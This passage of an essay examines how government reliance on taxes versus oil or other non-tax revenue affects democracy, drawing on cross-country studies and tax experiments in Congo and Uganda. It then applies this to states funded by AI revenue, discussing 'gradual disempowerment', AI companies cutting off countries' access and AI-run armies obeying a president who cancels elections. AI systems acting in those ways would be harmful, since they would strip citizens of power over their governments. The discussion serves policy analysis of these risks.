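Andersen and Ross went back to the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but find that oil has clearly held back transitions to democracy since about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments captured them in the 1970s. Choosing a cut-off date after seeing the data makes a pattern easier to find, but there is a good reason for this one, because oil profits that go to a foreign company don't free a ruler from depending on taxpayers.

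Prichard and his co-authors measured the government's income directly, for about 155 countries between 1990 and 2010. They separated taxes on oil and mining companies from other taxes, which most international datasets had lumped together. In 29 countries, ordinary taxes brought in less than 60 percent of government revenue. Only Venezuela, Botswana and Timor-Leste among them counted as democracies on average, even by a very loose definition. (Venezuela may not be a fluke. The political scientist Thad Dunning argued that in very unequal countries oil can help democracy, because the rich have less reason to fear that voters will tax them.)

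The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. When Prichard and colleagues compared all countries with each other, as Ross had done, countries that relied more on taxes tended to be more democratic. When they added country fixed effects, the coefficient fell from 4.4 to 0.3 on a 100-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. They point out that fixed effects bias the results downwards in a model like theirs. Two more elaborate methods found a strong link, but another, which relied on year-to-year changes, did not. In their 2018 version, they conclude that the effect builds up over the long term and comes mainly from oil, because governments receive a larger share of the money from oil than from other minerals.

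They also looked at taxes and non-tax revenue separately. Non-tax revenue was associated with less democracy in most of their tests. Total taxes had no consistent effect, and in some tests higher taxes were associated with less democracy. This agrees with Ross's result for taxes as a share of GDP. A ruler with plenty of non-tax revenue seems harder to remove, but there is little sign that raising taxes makes an autocracy democratic.

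Taxes could still have a real effect that doesn't show up in these data. If taxpayers win concessions by refusing to pay, revenue falls before democracy arrives, so a test for an earlier rise in taxes will miss the effect. A ruler might also concede first to collect more later. Prichard and his co-authors found that taxes predicted later democracy and that democracy also predicted later taxes.

They estimate that an autocracy with non-tax revenue of 2 percent of GDP has a 4.2 percent chance of becoming a democracy in any given year, compared with 0.4 percent for one with non-tax revenue of 20 percent of GDP. If those odds stayed the same for 20 years, the first country would have a 58 percent chance of becoming a democracy and the second an 8 percent chance.

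Non-tax revenue by itself made no significant difference to whether existing democracies survived, which fits Norway's experience. Weak taxation looked more dangerous. A democracy that gets 90 percent of its revenue from ordinary taxes has a 0.7 percent chance of becoming an autocracy in a given year, compared with 7 percent for one that gets 20 percent. Over 20 years, the chances are 13 percent and 78 percent.

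These figures are among the few that bear on whether a democracy could survive without taxpayers, and they are very uncertain. The margin of error for the 7 percent estimate runs from zero to about 19 percent. Hardly any democracies have relied so little on taxes, and the study's example is Nigeria. A state that collects little tax may also be weak in other ways, with courts and police that could not stop a coup. It would be rash to apply the estimate to a rich country with old institutions.

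### Experiments on what taxpayers demand

Unlike national figures, experiments can show whether taxes change what people do. The most ambitious took place in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government began sending collectors door to door for a property tax that only a few downtown firms had paid before. It chose at random which neighbourhoods the collectors would visit first.

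Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend Of Taxation*, compared 356 neighbourhoods. Tax collectors visited some of them, and 11.6 percent of owners there paid, compared with 0.1 percent in the rest. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or hand in an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31 percent, even though taking part cost the average person about a day's household income.

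Most people in the taxed neighbourhoods never paid. If the tax had affected only those who did, it would have had to prompt more than four in ten of them to start taking part. More likely, a visit from the collector was enough to prompt some people to take part, even if they didn't pay. Most residents had never been on a government register before, and those in taxed neighbourhoods came to believe that the government had more money, wasted less of it and owed them more. The visits may have increased participation partly by showing people that there was a government worth complaining to.

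Some participants clearly saw the tax as a bargain. The International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD), a research network, quotes one who asked why his district should pay "when the roads are in such disastrous condition". However, three quarters of the people at the meetings were men. Most residents were also facing the tax for the first time, and nobody knows whether they would still attend after a decade of being taxed.

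One explanation for such behaviour is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing money more than missing out on the same amount. Lucy Martin, an American political scientist, tested this explanation in games with 371 people in Kampala. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda* describes the games, in which a "leader" had 1,000 Ugandan shillings to share with a "citizen". In one version, the citizen received 1,000 shillings and paid 500 in tax, which the researchers doubled to make the leader's fund. In the other, the citizen received 500 and the fund came from outside. Either way, the citizen had 500 shillings and could pay 100 to fine the leader 400.

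The smallest share that citizens would accept without punishing the leader was 13 percent higher when they had paid tax, and 30 percent higher among wage-earning men. The tax made no difference when a bystander who had paid nothing decided on the fine. People seem to have been reacting to their own loss rather than to a general belief that leaders should take more care with tax money.

Many taxes are harder to notice because shops include them in their prices. In *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) ran 72 sessions of 16 people in Kampala, again with a fund of 1,000 shillings. Some players watched the experimenters take a sales tax from the shop and hand it to the leader. Others paid the same higher price without being reminded of the tax. Afterwards, only 30 percent of this second group could say where the leader's money had come from, compared with 69 percent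 of the first. Players who saw the tax demanded about 27 shillings more from the leader. A visible sales tax had much the same effect as a direct tax, and even the hidden tax led to more punishment than a windfall.

A difference of 27 shillings in 1,000 is small, but the same researchers found a similar pattern across 195 countries between 1980 and 2018. In all 3,003 versions of their model, higher direct taxes, such as income tax, were associated with less corruption, and the link was statistically significant in 93 percent of them. For indirect taxes, the link was significant in 11 percent. Causation could run the other way, since honest officials make an income tax easier to collect.

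In *Accountability and taxation*, Sjursen (2023) tested which feature of a tax makes people demand more from leaders. In her online game, a leader had $2 to invest for both players or keep, and a citizen could pay 5 cents to take 50 cents from the leader. Sjursen varied whether the players had worked for the money and whether it passed through the citizen's hands before the leader got it. Citizens who had both earned the money and paid it as tax were 0.19 standard deviations more willing to punish the leader. Neither feature had a significant effect alone. This doesn't quite match Martin's result, because by Sjursen's description the Ugandan players paid tax on money they had not earned.

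If Sjursen is right, governments that want demanding citizens should collect income tax after people have received their pay rather than through their employers. De la Cuesta and his co-authors are less worried about collection through employers, because an annual tax return reminds people what they have paid. That may be true in the United States, but most British employees never fill one in.

The effect may not extend to everyone, or to what people do outside a game. In an American survey experiment, Uz (2022) found that only people with high incomes punished the theft of income tax more severely than the theft of oil tax. Sjursen also reports an Indonesian experiment by Laura Paler, in which a simulated tax payment made people say they were more willing to monitor the government but had no significant effect on whether they took part in politics.

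### Whether governments give way

All these experiments measure how citizens behave. In the games, a fine always works because the leader cannot refuse it. In Kananga, the government organised the meetings and put out the box for evaluations, so people who took part ran little risk and the government gave up no power. Weigel's results show that a tax can bring people to a meeting, but not that anyone repaired the roads.

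Sjursen cites two studies of how local governments use different kinds of money, one in Colombia and one in Brazil. In Colombia, extra tax revenue improved public services much more than extra oil money did. In Brazil, extra tax revenue improved them, but grants from the central government did not. These results are more useful than another game would be, but both countries already held local elections, so mayors who feared losing office had a reason to listen that a dictator lacks.

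In 2017 the US Congress set a $10,000 limit on the state and local taxes people could deduct from their income for federal tax. This raised the effective cost of local taxes for many people without changing the local rates. A 2026 study, described in Washington State University's *Higher tax burden, less corruption*, found that a tax burden 1 percent higher went with 4.3 percent fewer corruption convictions the next year. The link was stronger where the opposition party and local journalists watched officials more closely.

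That estimate is doubtful. If it held for larger changes, a 10 percent higher tax burden would be followed by about 35 percent fewer convictions. Corruption cases can take years to reach court, so many convictions in the following year must have been for crimes officials committed before the burden rose. Closer scrutiny should also expose more crimes at first, which would raise convictions. The finding about journalists and opposition parties is more believable, because angry taxpayers can do little about corruption that nobody reports.

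An autocrat who faces angry taxpayers can give them a say, but he can also arrest the organisers, borrow, find a foreign patron or move the tax into shop prices, where fewer people will notice it. Taxpayers have to organise before they can punish him for refusing them a say. Sjursen deliberately left the problem of organising out of her game by pairing each leader with a single citizen. Prichard and his co-authors think taxpayers are more likely to win concessions in democracies, where they can already meet, protest and vote.

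## What the argument implies for states funded by AI

If AI takes over most paid work, governments will lose most of their income tax and may depend on money from AI instead. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that such governments would treat their people much as the worst oil states treat theirs. In their account, companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. Governments then get their money from corporate taxes on companies that build or use AI, and no longer need their people's taxes. Spending on schools or unemployment benefits no longer earns them anything, so they cut it.

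Jan Kulveit and his co-authors call a broader version of this "gradual disempowerment", which can happen without any AI rebelling. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) summarises it as a process in which AI outcompetes people in nearly every role, so the government stops needing their support and they lose their influence over the state.

Whether AI replaces most work is a question about technology, and whether governments get a share of the profits depends largely on tax law. Fiscal sociology bears on the next claim, that a government which does not need its people's taxes has no reason to serve them. The reason Drago and Laine describe is partly a return on investment. A government pays for schools because educated people earn more and pay more tax. This gives the government a reason to look after people, but it gives them no power over the government. In the bargaining model, people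 have power because they can refuse to pay.

Rulers also need people as soldiers and officials. Drago and Laine point out that leaders cannot have an economy or an army without people, and they expect AI and robots to replace people in both. This is closer to Tilly's argument than to Huntington's. If a state still needed a million human soldiers, it would have to keep them loyal even if none of them paid tax. A state with an army of drones could take the taxes it needed by force and ignore the people who paid them. AI would also make it easier to find out what people own and to catch those who cheat. The difficulty of doing both was part of the reason Levi's rulers sought cooperation.

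Two oil states that Drago and Laine discuss show how much depends on things other than revenue. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had lived under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain Oman's welfare state by the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones would remove that threat. (Irwin and his co-authors write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for at least the last two.)

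### A shortage may come first

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. They think the curse is taking hold when other countries' budgets start to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's. But they also praise Norway for escaping the resource curse, so a budget like Norway's is a strange warning sign.

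Most rich countries are a long way from this point. In *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a brief for the research institute RAND, Wenger (2026) estimates that taxes on labour make up about two-thirds of US federal revenue. Over the next 15 years, AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work. Wenger expects highly paid workers such as lawyers and software developers, who pay a large share of income tax, to lose the most.

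Price and Suresh (2026) argue in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, the longer RAND report, that whether AI revenue would replace the lost taxes depends on how companies price AI. If a few monopolists own the best systems, most of the lost wages become profits, but the government would have to roughly double corporate tax rates to collect as much from profits as it does from wages. If competition makes AI cheap, prices fall and there is little profit to tax. In that case the government loses income tax revenue without gaining a replacement comparable to oil revenue, and Drago and Laine's argument fails because it depends on AI making the state rich.

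Some economists expect no shortage of tax revenue. ITIF (2026), an American think tank, argues that the tax base would shrink only if labour's share of income fell dramatically and stayed low for years. It considers this highly unlikely because displaced workers will find other jobs. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project that rapid AI growth could add as much as $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, though the gain could be smaller if more of the growth goes to owners of capital.

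A government can collect more money and still run short. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union, where governments take 37 percent of labour income in tax and 19.6 percent of capital income. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of all tasks in private business and 2.5 percent in public services. The economy grows by 12 percent, but wages rise by 2.8 percent and capital income by 23 percent. About 4.5 percent of all income moves from labour to capital. Because governments tax capital at a rate 17.4 percentage points lower, they lose revenue worth about 0.79 percent of the economy (4.5 × 0.174).

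The deficit rises by 0.87 percent of the economy if public services grow in line with what people want, but falls by 1.54 percent if governments freeze services at today's level. Governments could expand services by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 percent. The pressure on budgets is greatest in Slovakia, which has the widest gap between its taxes on labour and capital, and smallest in Luxembourg. If foreigners own the new machines, the deficit can rise even if governments freeze services.

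These are scenarios, not forecasts, and the model leaves out any rise in unemployment. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* points out that job losses would make the shortage worse, because voters would press for help for those affected.

A government in this position is more like Schumpeter's indebted princes than like the emir of Kuwait. It has to raise taxes, cut services or borrow, and the first two raise the price of government in Ross's sense. Under the bargaining model, taxpayers have the most to gain from attaching conditions at this point. But the government will seek money from whoever has it, and by then that may be the owners of AI companies rather than former wage earners. If AI revenue later covers its spending, the government will need ordinary taxpayers much less. People who want lasting rights over AI wealth would therefore do better to demand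 them during the shortage.

### What governments would tax

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out what a government should tax as human work loses its value. They give the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, as

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly people's work responds to tax. With ε at 0.5, the limit is 46 percent of output when capital gets 40 percent of income, and just under 10 percent when capital gets 90 percent. No tax rate on wages can get around this.

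Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes in what they call Stage 1, when people earn little from work but still consume most of what the economy produces. Anyone who spends money pays these taxes, whether the money came from wages or shares. Unlike a tax on capital income, they do not discourage saving.

In Stage 2, AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use a growing share of it for their own purposes. Sales taxes would miss that share, so the government would have to take part of the AI systems' capital each year. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to a harvest, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4 percent. If AI capital earns 20 percent a year and people are less willing to postpone consumption, the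 best rate is about 11 percent.

The harvest helps ordinary people only if the government passes it on, which Drago and Laine doubt it would do. Consumption taxes also have a political weakness. In the Kampala experiments, players demanded less from their leader when the sales tax was hidden in the price. And if people without wages live on government transfers, a tax on their shopping would only return some of the government's own money, so they would have very little to withhold even though they pay tax.

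### Three ways to collect AI revenue

Boucoyannis, Ross, and Bates and Lien were not writing about AI, so any prediction about AI revenue from their work is an inference. Suppose a government spends 100, of which 70 comes from AI, 20 from other taxes on citizens and 10 from borrowing. How the government collects the 70 greatly affects Ross's measure.

| Who receives the AI income first | Taxes as a share of spending | Citizens' own taxes as a share of spending |
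|---|---|---|
| A few AI companies, which pay tax on it | 90% | 20% |
| The state, as owner | 20% | 20% |
| Citizens, who pay tax on their shares | 90% | 90% |

Ross's ratio is the same whether companies or citizens pay the 70. But he interprets it as the price citizens pay for government, and when companies pay, citizens pay no more than they would under state ownership. If his explanation is right, what citizens pay, shown in the last column, should predict pressure on the government better than the ratio does.

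If a few companies pay most of the tax, the bargaining model predicts that the government will listen to them. Like Bates and Lien's merchants, these companies can move their wealth out of the government's reach by transferring ownership of their software to affiliates in low-tax countries. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, suggests that AI companies could also launch the equivalent of a national strike against a country by cutting off its access to their AI. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, warns that governments dependent on taxes from big technology companies might answer to a narrower group of corporate interests.

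The compellence model gives a more hopeful prediction if the state is strong. English nobles went to Parliament partly because the crown took so much from them, and Parliament also heard petitions from everyone else. If a government could tax AI companies heavily through a legislature the public elects, those companies might have a reason to defend the legislature. A government too weak to tax them would look more like Castile, where the nobles paid nothing and the towns dealt with the king without them.

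**The state could own the AI, or a fund of shares in it.** It would then be a new kind of domain state, with income from data centres instead of a prince's estates. Goldscheid wanted something similar. Price and Suresh mention nationalisation as one option if a few companies make windfall profits. Korinek and Lockwood see a sovereign wealth fund as insurance, because its returns would probably rise when tax revenue from wages fell.

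The same feature makes it the worst arrangement on the bargaining model, because the government would be richest when its people had the least to offer. Taken literally, Ross's ten-year coefficient of 2.22 implies that this state would score about 1.6 points lower on his 10-point democracy scale than one with a ratio of 90 percent. But the coefficient reflects a correlation from the late twentieth century, which may not hold for a state funded by AI. On the compellence model, if the state never has to tax the powerful, they have no shared burden to argue about in an assembly. The assembly might still survive if people needed it for something else, as they needed the English Parliament for justice.

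Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, but it supplements high taxes and has never had to replace them.

**Citizens own the shares and pay tax on the income.** *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and his co-authors, argues that people would still have income after wages disappeared, because humans would own the capital. But it concedes that only a small fraction of people would own that capital by default. Korinek and Lockwood discuss a remedy called Universal Basic Capital, which would give everyone a stake in AI companies.

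Ross's result supports this arrangement, since citizens would pay for most government spending. The compellence model also supports it if the government taxes the largest shareholders along with everyone else, because rich and poor would then share an interest in how it spends the money.

The bargaining model is less encouraging, because in it accountability depends on whether citizens can withhold the tax. If citizens may not sell their shares, the shares are as easy to tax as land, and the government can deduct the tax before paying the dividend. If they may sell, people who need cash will sell, and ownership will probably become concentrated again. Such a tax might not make people more demanding either, since nobody works for a dividend on a share the government gave them. Sjursen found an effect only for earned money, though the Kampala players also minded losing money they had been given.

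### A tax on AI use

In March 2026, Irwin and his co-authors proposed that researchers work on a "token tax". Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. AI companies usually charge by the token, and the tax would be a percentage of that charge. Governments would collect it where the customer is, so a company could not avoid it by moving its data centres or profits abroad. In Bates and Lien's terms, this makes AI wealth less mobile and should weaken the companies' bargaining position. A country without AI companies of its own would also get some revenue.

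The companies would have a reason to under-report their token counts, so under the proposal the cloud providers that run the models would check them. If they cannot, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model itself. Irwin and his co-authors admit that the first two methods do not work reliably yet.

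They want governments to pass such taxes early because a state that already depends on AI revenue will have lost its incentive to look after citizens. But in reply to the objection that the tax would slow innovation, they suggest phasing it in only once AI profits reach "transformative levels". A legislature could do both by passing a law now that takes effect when profits reach that level. A later government could still repeal the law, or keep the tax and spend the money on itself.

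The tax would also protect jobs less than the label "robot tax" suggests. To avoid discouraging investment, it would apply only to final consumers, not businesses. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay no tax, while someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe would. And if the tax is hidden in the price of a subscription, few people will notice that they are funding the government. Whether the law gives citizens a claim to the money that they can enforce in court matters more than the early date.

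Small countries may struggle to introduce such a tax alone. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and his co-authors propose that groups of countries act together, as the EU did on data protection.

### Whether existing rights would last

Many countries already have voting rights, whatever first produced them, and those rights may well survive even if states stop needing taxpayers. Pensioners vote, and few politicians ignore them, although many pensioners get more from the government than they pay in tax.

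Most oil states were not democracies before they found oil, which also weakens the comparison with them. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This agrees with Prichard and his co-authors' findings on non-tax revenue and the survival of democracies. On this evidence, AI revenue would threaten people in autocracies much more than people in democracies such as Denmark.

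Drago and Laine reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway. They also argue that oil states, unlike states funded by AI, still need people to run the government and the army, and have a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. They accept that institutions change slowly, but expect incentives to shape them in the long run because states compete. They support this with a comparison from a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons gave power to a small elite in chariots. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and inequality fell. If AI lets a state win wars without its people, states that keep spending money on their people may fall behind.

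Carvalho makes a similar argument about elites, who have always depended on other people's work and military service. If they no longer did, they would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with terrible consequences.

A government can have an incentive to take away people's rights without being able to do it, and pensioners are a good test of the difference. Drago and Laine could say that pensioners are safe only because workers and soldiers keep the system going. That may be true, but then the protection comes mainly from the people who carry out orders. A president who wants to cancel an election today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI did those jobs and obeyed the president, he or she could cancel elections even while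 people still paid all their taxes.
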